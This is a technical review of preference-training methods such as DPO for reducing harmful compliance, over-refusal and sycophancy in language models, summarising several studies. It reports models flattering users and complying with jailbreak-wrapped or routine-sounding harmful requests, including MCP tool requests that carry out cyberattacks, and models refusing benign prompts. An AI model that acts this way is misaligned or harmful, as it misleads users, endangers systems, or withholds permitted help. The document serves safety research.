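| DPO plus imitation term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the least similar 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the imitation term |

Filtering worked better than the imitation term even though the chosen refusals still lost probability, presumably to other refusals. A fall in the chosen response's probability is therefore a poor warning sign by itself, because the damage depends on which responses gain that probability.

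The filtered set had only about 18 pairs, and most pairs with low similarity scores contained one refusal and one compliant answer. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more lowered refusal rates again. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, also lowered the refusal rate. A developer with reliable labels could get much of the benefit by discarding ties, as many of the recipes described earlier do.

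The models being trained had written neither response in the human-labelled pairs. These off-policy pairs did no harm, while the models' own pairs did a great deal of harm. The human-labelled pairs were harmless here because each contained the intended contrast. The comparison isn't perfect, since Razin and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately and used one a fifth as high for the human-labelled pairs.

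### Self-generated pairs that did work

The later *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) seems to suggest the opposite. It compared seven sources of pairs for safety training and got the safest models by training each one on pairs it had written entirely by itself.

The experiments used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each was first fine-tuned on a mixture of general and safety data, then trained with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, with the same prompts every time. GPT-4o rated the models' responses to 100 harmful requests from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful compliance. In the table, "best" and "worst" refer to a reward model's choices.

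| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 16% | 3% | 29% | 14% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 30% | 5% | 39% | 22% |
| Human-preferred, original data | Human-rejected, original data | 27% | 25% | 41% | 26% |
| Best from 6 small models | Worst from 6 small models | 26% | 17% | 40% | 28% |
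| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 56% | 52% | 66% | 54% |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | 50% | 62% | 68% | 55% |
| Human-preferred, original data | The model's own | 64% | 56% | 68% | 57% |

The rejected responses in the best preference dataset and in the three worst all came from the model itself, so on-policy rejected responses clearly weren't enough to make a model safe.

Wang, Chen and colleagues blame a shortcut in training, where the student could satisfy the DPO loss by moving towards GPT-4o's style without learning anything about harm. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen response and the student wrote the rejected one, a simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly, and the loss dropped to nearly zero within a few steps. When the student wrote both responses, the classifier's scores for them overlapped and the loss fell slowly. Across all the models and datasets,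 the safest results came from pairs that were moderately easy to tell apart.

They then looked for the shortcut and didn't find it. Training on pairs that ranked human-preferred responses above the student's own gave a harmful compliance rate of 51%. The rate was 49% after they matched the average lengths of the two groups of responses, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test prompts, none of these differs reliably from 51%.

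Another explanation would also account for those failed repairs. In the three worst sets, responses were rejected simply because the student had written them, so DPO penalised even good refusals. The effects of such indiscriminate rejections cancel out on average at first. In the best set, a reward model selected the rejected responses for being bad, which gave DPO real failures to train against. Matching lengths or removing formatting doesn't stop a set from rejecting good refusals.

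Wang, Chen and colleagues describe a version that could help separate these explanations, in which GPT-4o and the student both contribute responses and a reward model picks the best and worst. Their full results table omits this version. The closest substitutes are the two pools with many authors, where a reward model also picked the responses. Both pools did far better on average than the sets without selection, which suggests that selection matters a great deal. Both also did worse than self-generated pairs in all six models, so the source probably matters too, though some gaps are tiny (27% against 30% for Qwen2-7B).

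The same selection may explain why self-generated pairs helped here and backfired for Razin and colleagues. Picking the best and worst of several responses is more likely than comparing just two to put a harmful response in the rejected half, especially in a model with less safety training. But the results don't include the models' harmful compliance before DPO, so we can't tell how varied their responses were, or whether the worst sets made the models more dangerous or merely failed to improve them.

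The way a study counts refusals can change how the data sources rank. Wang, Chen and colleagues also used an older measure, which counts an attack as successful unless the response contains a stock refusal phrase such as an apology. By that measure, data from the pool of 11 models matched self-generated pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and beat them for the other five models. Mistral-7B-v0.3 trained on self-generated pairs had a harmful compliance rate of 68% by the phrase count but 3% by GPT-4o's ratings, apparently because it gave harmless answers without using a stock refusal phrase. The study did not test over-refusal, so it does not show which data made the models refuse the most benign requests. Average scores on five general benchmarks hardly differed between the sources and would not have revealed differences in refusal or over-refusal.

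### Harmful compliance with a visible cause

OLMo 2 7B became more willing to comply with some harmful requests during DPO, just as its successor, OLMo 3, became more sycophantic. For OLMo 2, it was possible to find preference pairs that taught the behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes harmful requests that came with an extra, innocuous instruction. The model refused these requests after supervised fine-tuning but often complied after DPO. Without the extra instruction, it refused at both stages. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

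Xiao and Aranguri ranked the 378,000 preference pairs by internal activity, using the method that later failed to explain OLMo 3's sycophancy. The top-ranked pairs were easy to interpret. Their prompts were harmful or explicit, the chosen responses complied, and the rejected responses refused.

The pairs at the bottom of the ranking had the opposite labels, with refusals chosen over compliant answers. Some of these seem to reward over-refusal, such as one where the chosen response declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. In a pair near the top, the chosen response was a poem mocking a public figure's looks, though a developer worried about over-refusal might have chosen it on purpose. The dataset rewarded compliance on some borderline requests and refusal on others that were no worse, which is a poor way to teach a model which requests to refuse.

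They tested the ranking by changing the data and repeating DPO:

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Keep those pairs but swap chosen and rejected | 78% |
| Remove the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not increase over-refusal on XSTest, a set of benign prompts that sound dangerous. Swapping the labels slightly lowered the model's score on school mathematics.

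Removing the pairs stops them from rewarding compliance, and this reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the labels instead reduced them by 78%. Swapping also trains the model to prefer refusals to compliant answers written by a pool of 20 models. Off-policy rejected responses can therefore reduce this failure, though the chosen refusals may account for some of the additional reduction.

If all 20 models had contributed equally, removing four would have discarded the roughly 37% of pairs with at least one response from them, far more than the 8% that the ranking removed. Some of the larger effect may come from discarding more data. The larger effect could also mean that the four models influenced the student more broadly, as the teachers of OLMo 3 did.

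Sycophancy in OLMo 3 was much harder to trace than harmful compliance. The most likely reason is that a single pair can contain both a refusal and a compliant response, while abandoning a correct answer takes a second turn of conversation, which few of OLMo 3's pairs contained. A language model judge that compared only the toxicity of the two responses also found many of the pairs responsible for harmful compliance, although filtering by its ranking helped less than filtering by internal activity. A developer can therefore catch some causes of harmful compliance by reading the data.

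### A common failure that survived training

Preference training can have disappointing results for reasons other than a low failure rate. In *MCP Safety Training*, Halloran (2025) studied models that can read and change files through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. The harmful requests sounded friendly and routine, but fulfilling them would carry out a known kind of cyberattack. Existing safety training did little to help because the requests lacked the alarming words that usually prompt a refusal.

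Halloran sampled ten responses to each request and counted the request as refused only if all ten were refusals. Llama-3.1-8B did best of the eight models, refusing 23.8% of requests by this measure. It was also the best model after DPO, at 34%, but about two-thirds of the requests still got at least one response that wasn't a refusal.

Requiring a model to refuse a request in all ten trials is harsh, but sensible when a single failure to refuse can compromise a computer. A model that independently refused 90% of the time would pass on only 35% of requests. Average refusal rates were around four times the strict all-ten rates, both before and after DPO, so most of the models probably failed often by either measure. Failures were common enough to leave DPO plenty of room to reduce them.

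The training pairs may explain part of the weak result. For every harmful request, the chosen response was the same fixed refusal message, and the rejected response was the list of tool commands that would carry out the attack. The model generated neither. In Halloran's examples, the untrained models instead responded with cheerful offers of help and questions about the user's files. DPO could learn to rank the refusal above the commands without making those replies less likely. This remains a guess, because Halloran did not try using the models' own compliant responses as the rejected ones.

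For one 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the training loss settled early, and increasing the number of passes over the training data from 30 to 90 brought no further gain. On a small Llama model, Halloran tried ten versions of the DPO loss, and the standard one did best.

Llama-3.1-8B was able to refuse these requests. When Halloran retrieved similar harmful and benign examples from the training data and put them in the prompt, the untrained model's strict refusal rate rose to 73.4%. The DPO-trained model reached 79.8% with the same method. The examples increased refusals far more in the prompt than they had as training pairs. All the models still accepted almost every benign request, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything.

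### When sycophancy falls and refusal stays put

Harmful compliance can look like an extreme form of sycophancy, since in both cases the model gives the user what they want when it shouldn't. If both had the same cause, reducing sycophancy might also make a model refuse more. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this on three Qwen3.5 models in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*. They use "sycophancy" to mean excessive flattery or validation, not giving up a correct answer.

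Fine-tuning on 1,000 sycophantic responses mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones made the models more sycophantic. In some runs, the researchers also added a direction associated with sycophancy to the model's internal activity throughout training, then removed it before testing. The model was less sycophantic after these runs because the added direction had already supplied some of the sycophancy, leaving less for it to learn.

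After ordinary fine-tuning, the largest model, with 35 billion parameters, gave sycophantic answers to 345 of 400 test prompts. After fine-tuning with the added direction, it gave sycophantic answers to 131, a fall of 62%. Direct refusals of harmful requests rose from 237 to 242 out of 296, a relative increase of 2.1%.

Those two percentages exaggerate the contrast a little, because one measures a fall in failures and the other a rise in successes. The model already refused 80% of the harmful requests, so refusals could not have risen by more than 25%. The number of harmful requests it failed to refuse fell from 59 to 54, or by about 8%. That is still small compared with 62%, and a difference of five requests could easily be chance. Adding random directions sometimes raised refusals by at least as much.

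The smaller models were less consistent. At the same injection strength, the 2-billion-parameter model's sycophancy rate fell by 43 percentage points and its refusal rate by 7. At twice that strength, its refusal rate was 75.7%, compared with 41.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The 9-billion-parameter model became much less sycophantic at one of the stronger settings, while its refusal rate fell slightly. Injection strength evidently affects refusal in ways that the sycophancy score doesn't predict.

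A link between sycophancy and refusal did appear when users pressured the model. Wang, Zou and Wu added a few sentences of praise, trust or disappointment to each harmful request, urging the model to comply. Before any fine-tuning, the largest model refused 91.9% of these requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic responses cut that to 64.2%, and a stronger injection than before brought it back to 90.5%. Sycophancy may therefore weaken refusal mainly when the request itself invites sycophancy. Wang, Zou and Wu selected these settings from a wide range and treat some of them as exploratory, so the size of the recovery is less certain than its direction.

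The experiment shows that sycophancy can change greatly while direct refusal barely changes, so a developer can't use one rate to estimate the other. It can't show how DPO would affect either rate, because the training used no preference pairs or rejected responses, and the 62% fall is relative to a model that Wang, Zou and Wu had just trained to be sycophantic.

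## Finding out why training had no effect, and obtaining failures

A preference-training run can leave a failure rate unchanged for at least five reasons. The model may rarely have failed before training, the training set may have had too few pairs, the rejected responses may have been ones the model would never write, the update may have been too small, or the test may have been too crude to detect a change. Collecting more of the model's own failures helps if there were too few pairs or the rejected responses were unrealistic, but it wastes money in the other three cases.

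| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Little to reduce | Measure the failure rate before training, under test conditions | The test could not detect even a fall to zero |
| Too few pairs | Cut a training set that did work down to the same number of pairs | The smaller set stops working |
| Responses the model would not write | Substitute the model's own failures and keep everything else the same | The new set works |
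| Too small an update | Raise the learning rate, add passes or lower β | The failure rate starts to move |
| Insensitive measure | Test the base model with an instruction to fail | The scores barely change |

These checks take little computing time or money at small scale. Chen and colleagues needed well under an hour on one graphics processor for each counselling run, and they spent about $8 on model calls to build and judge all their data.

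### Reading a null result

The failure profile has to be measured under the same conditions as the test. Qwen3 capitulated in 8.5% of its replies at temperature 0.9, but in at most 3.5% under greedy decoding, which the test used.

Training may also have no effect because there are too few pairs. Qwen2.5 trained on 20 capitulation pairs and 700 confrontation pairs, and only the larger set had a clear effect. Chen and colleagues don't list a run on 20 of the confrontation pairs, which would have shown whether so few pairs of any kind could change this model. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, an April 2026 study of sycophancy, 1,000 pairs was the smallest set that measurably changed Gemma-2-2B, which agreed with users' false beliefs 52% of the time. A few hundred pairs can evidently be too few even for a very common failure.

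The number of ties in a side-by-side comparison gives a rough idea of the size of an update. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 against confrontation, the judge called 24 of the 142 persistence comparisons ties at β = 0.5, 16 at β = 0.3 and 8 at β = 0.05. The win rate was the same at the first two settings, so the drop in ties was the only sign that lowering β had changed more of the replies. Reading a few replies before interpreting any score also helps. Training Qwen2.5 and Llama in a 16-bit number format caused an overflow within a few steps, and the broken model lost every persistence comparison.

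Whether training seems to have an effect can depend on the measure. Training against confrontation raised Qwen3's average attunement score from 2.25 to 2.39 out of 3, which was within the margin of error, but a side-by-side comparison of the trained model with its base showed a clear gain. Instructing the base model to fail shows whether a measure can detect more failures, but not whether there is room to detect fewer.

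### Swapping and shuffling the labels

In a label swap, the developer retrains the base model on the same pairs with chosen and rejected exchanged. If the failure rate rises, the pairs carry information about the failure, the update was large enough and the test works. The original training then probably had no effect because the base model's failure rate was already too low to fall much. If the rate doesn't change with either labeling, the problem is in the pairs, the update or the test.

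The swap is particularly useful for rare failures because their rate has much more room to rise than to fall. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting a fourfold cut in the 3% model's odds of failing takes about 580 responses per model, while detecting a fourfold increase takes about 155. For the 0.1% model, the figures are 17,400 and 4,400.

A swap can also reveal things that reading the data can't, as it did for the neutral-looking pairs in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*.

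Swapping the preferred and rejected responses is less informative when the failures are scripted. The swap trains the model towards a response it would never write, so a rise in the failure rate doesn't show that penalising the same response would have lowered the rate. Swapped pairs can also damage the model generally, as they did in OLMo 3.

A sham run, the placebo described earlier, shuffles the labels instead. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, the real pairs covered users who were wrong and users who were right in equal numbers, so that a model couldn't succeed by always disagreeing. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. The sham runs tested whether training in general disturbs a probe for false statements (a classifier that reads the model's internal activity). Sham training changed the probe's score by at most 0.002, while real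 training changed it by up to 0.026. To explain a change in behaviour, a developer would compare failure rates after the real and sham runs in the same way.

Shuffling the chosen and rejected labels removes the preference, but it also stops training the model towards good responses, because good and bad responses become equally common under both labels. To measure the effect of the chosen responses alone, the developer needs another run that fine-tunes only on them.

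### Sampling more, and at a higher temperature

Suppose the developer has ruled out the other causes and needs 500 examples of a failure that occurs in 0.1% of responses. Ordinary sampling would require about 500,000 responses. At 300 tokens each, that is 150 million tokens, which would take a little over eight hours on a processor generating 5,000 tokens a second across many parallel requests.

Sorting the responses could take much longer. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of good responses would flag about 5,000 of them along with the 500 real failures, and a person who spent half a minute on each flagged response would need about 46 hours. The model that fails 3% of the time would produce 500 failures in about 16,700 responses, and the judge would wrongly flag only about 160 good ones.

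Failures found this way are ones the model actually produces, though they may cluster on a few prompts. Methods that draw fewer samples can easily miss them. Wan and colleagues, for example, draw at least three responses to a prompt and stop when another is unlikely to improve on the best by enough to justify drawing it. Over seven rounds of DPO on mathematics, this gave about the same accuracy as always drawing sixteen, and the number of samples it used fell as the model's answers became more consistent.

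The model with a 3% failure rate would give three good responses in a row 91% of the time, so this method would often stop before a failure appeared. The method also replaces extremely low scores with the average so that they don't distort its estimates. A developer looking for failures wants those low scores, so they would have to redesign the method to search for the worst response instead of the best.

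Raising the temperature can produce more failures from the same number of samples. If a model chooses between two opening words and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1% at temperature 1, that probability rises to about 1% at temperature 1.5 and about 3% at temperature 2. The gain for whole responses can be much smaller, as it was in Broadwater's tests.

A high temperature also affects every word after the opening, so the extra failures may ramble in ways the model's ordinary failures don't, and DPO could train the model to avoid the rambling. The developer could raise the temperature only for the opening words, which should leave the rest of the response more natural.

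### Choosing and searching for prompts

When failures cluster on a few prompts, choosing the right prompts reduces the number of responses needed far more than raising the temperature does. Suppose the 0.1% model fails 10% of the time on 10 of 1,000 prompts and never on the rest. Sampling each prompt eight times would produce about 8 failures, spread over 5 or 6 prompts. Reaching 500 failures by sampling only those prompts would then take about 4,900 more responses. The total would be around 13,000 responses, compared with 500,000 when sampling all the prompts equally.

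The drawback is that all 500 failures would come from the same few prompts, and a model trained on them might learn little about other prompts. The final test also needs prompts that the developer didn't select for failures, since the selected ones greatly overstate the failure rate.

An automated search writes new prompts instead of choosing among old ones. Typically one model proposes prompts, a judge scores the target model's responses, and the search keeps and varies the prompts that cause the most failures. Even without a search, stronger prompts can produce many more failures, as GPT-5.5's escalating rebuttals did with OLMo 3.

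Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, wrapped harmful requests in existing jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, for instance by asking it to play a role or by hiding the request in a long list of harmless ones. The researchers kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

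These failures are the model's own, but they occur on unusual prompts. Training might teach the model to recognise the disguise without making it safer on ordinary requests. The model might also start refusing harmless requests written in the same style, and the results below suggest it did.

### Telling a model to fail

In contrastive prompting, which the 2023 method RLCD popularised, the developer tells the model to behave well for one response and badly for the other, then removes the instructions and trains on the pair with the plain prompt. Nearly every response sampled with the instruction to behave badly can be a failure, however rare the behaviour normally is.

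The difficulty is that the model wrote the bad response to a prompt that training never shows it. Let $y$ be a response, $x$ the plain prompt and $c$ the instruction to fail. The ratio

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,c)}$$

measures how much less likely the response becomes when the instruction disappears. Weighting the instructed failures by $w$ would in theory recover the mix of failures that the model produces naturally. In long responses the ratio varies so widely that a few samples would carry nearly all the weight, but the developer can still use it to discard the least natural failures.

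Chen and colleagues tried to keep their scripted failures realistic by asking for a warm tone throughout in capitulations and warning against cartoonish hostility in confrontations. However, the replies were off-policy in two ways, because they were scripted and a different model wrote them. In the pilot, neither kind of failure had a measurable effect, although the small update could explain both results.

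Training against failures that the model was instructed to produce can work, as it did when Ling and colleagues used NPO to make Llama less sycophantic. But Llama already sided with users on nine in ten prompts without the instruction, so the result is little evidence that the method works for rare failures.

### Earlier checkpoints

An older version of the model may still often fail in a way that later training made rare. If the older version fails 35% of the time and the current model fails 3% of the time, the older version produces nearly twelve times as many failures per sample.

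*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier checkpoint to address a related problem in self-rewarding training, where a model repeatedly scores its own responses and trains with DPO on the best and worst. Over four rounds with Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between chosen and rejected scores shrank ninefold. The researchers then added the initial model's responses to the candidates for the rejected response, and those of a temporary, further-trained model to the candidates for the chosen one. After two rounds, with similar compute, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. Because both the chosen and rejected responses changed, it is unclear how much of the gain came from using the older model. The benchmark also measures general quality rather than a particular failure.

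Wang and colleagues argue that the DPO gradient vanishes when the two responses in a pair are similar. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments suggest that training on such pairs can even make a model worse, since training on very similar refusals made their models comply more often.

Failures taken from an old checkpoint may be ones that the model has already stopped making. If its remaining failures are of a different kind, pairs built from that checkpoint would penalise the wrong thing. The method also depends on the older model being worse. OLMo 3 was less sycophantic before DPO than after it, so for sycophancy the earlier checkpoint would be a better source of chosen responses.

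### Repeated rounds

A developer can sample failures, train against them, and sample again from the improved model. Each round makes failures rarer, so they are harder to collect in the next round. The table is based on three assumptions: every round divides the odds of failure by four, the developer draws eight samples for each of 1,000 prompts, and the failure rate is the same on every prompt.

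| Round | Failure rate at the start | Prompts with mixed responses | Responses needed for 500 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 968 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 636 | 4,200 |
| 3 | 3.3% | 233 | 15,400 |
| 4 | 0.83% | 65 | 60,000 |
| 5 | 0.21% | 17 | 238,000 |

By the later rounds, getting the same number of failures takes about four times as much work each time. The assumption is also optimistic, because 17 mixed prompts are unlikely to have the same effect as 968.

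Repeated training rounds can also push other traits much further than the developer intended. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then repeatedly trained them on their own outputs. With plain fine-tuning, the trait usually faded or stayed the same. They also used DPO, with the latest model's responses as the chosen ones and the initial model's as the rejected ones. The trait then often grew, in some runs to an extreme, if each round continued from the previous round's weights, but mostly did not grow if each round restarted from the initial model.

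The mathematics of DPO suggests why restarting matters. Roe and colleagues used the checkpoint at the start of each round as the reference model, so $\beta$ held the model near its most recent version and not near the original. If the reward stayed the same and every round reached the exact solution, $k$ continuing rounds would produce

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

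where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. This is the same as one round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. Five rounds at $\beta=0.5$ would allow as much movement as a single round at 0.1.

The experiment strengthened traits rather than trying to remove failures, and it used only 12 test questions per trait, but it is still relevant to using old checkpoints for rejected responses. Drawing those responses from the initial model preserves the contrast as failures become rare, but the contrast then includes every other difference between the initial model and the current one. In the experiment, coherence scores often stayed fairly high as the trait grew, even though the models' sentences became much shorter, so a general quality score might not reveal these other differences.

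### Training without sampled failures

When a particular cue causes a model's failures, consistency training avoids the search for them. Irpan and colleagues ask the model a clean question, then train it to respond the same way when the prompt also contains a jailbreak or a user's wrong opinion. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) does this by ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own response to the clean question. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead makes the model's internal activations on the two prompts more alike.

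For comparison, the researchers ran DPO with the clean response as chosen and the response to the altered prompt as rejected. The table shows how often each model picked a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

| Model | Before training | DPO | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1% | 28.0% | 38.3% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9% | 33.9% | 26.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2% | 27.5% | 20.5% | 19.9% |
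| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6% | 28.1% | 20.0% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0% | 27.0% | 10.8% | 13.3% |

DPO worked best on the model that failed most often and made the one that failed least often nearly twice as sycophantic. This is consistent with DPO needing rejected answers that are real failures. The sycophancy pairs apparently included questions on which the user's opinion had not swayed the model. If Gemini was swayed about as often in training as in the test, the rejected answer wasn't sycophantic in about six in seven of its pairs. The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because it covers only five models, which also differ in size and training.

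The jailbreak experiment provides a useful contrast, because there every pair set a refusal against a harmful answer. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Training | Complies with harmful requests (ClearHarm) | Complies with harmful requests (WildguardTest) | Answers harmless requests (XSTest) | Answers harmless requests (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
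| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

When every pair contained a genuine failure, DPO was about as effective as BCT on Gemini, and it was better on ClearHarm for three of the four Gemma models. All five models answered fewer of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts after DPO than after BCT, though with only 105 such prompts, most of the differences could be due to chance. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples to discourage over-refusal would help, but they did not include any.

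BCT doesn't require sampled failures, but it trains only weakly against rare ones. Suppose a model never fails on the clean prompt, fails with probability $p$ when the cue is present, and otherwise responds identically. The part of the BCT loss that training can remove is $-\log(1-p)$. If the model's only parameter is the log-odds of failure, the gradient of that loss is $p$, or 0.35, 0.03 and 0.001 for the three example models. In the same model, a DPO pair that sets a good response against one of the model's own failures has an initial gradient of the same size whatever $p$ is.

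It also requires a version of the prompt on which the model behaves well. For a factual question, the developer can get one by leaving out the user's opinion. The counselling prompt can't leave out the client's refusal to change, because the model is supposed to respond to it, but the developer could add an instruction instead. One sentence telling Qwen3 to roll with resistance improved its attunement more than DPO did at the standard settings. The model could then be trained to give those replies without the sentence, though Chen and colleagues did not try this.
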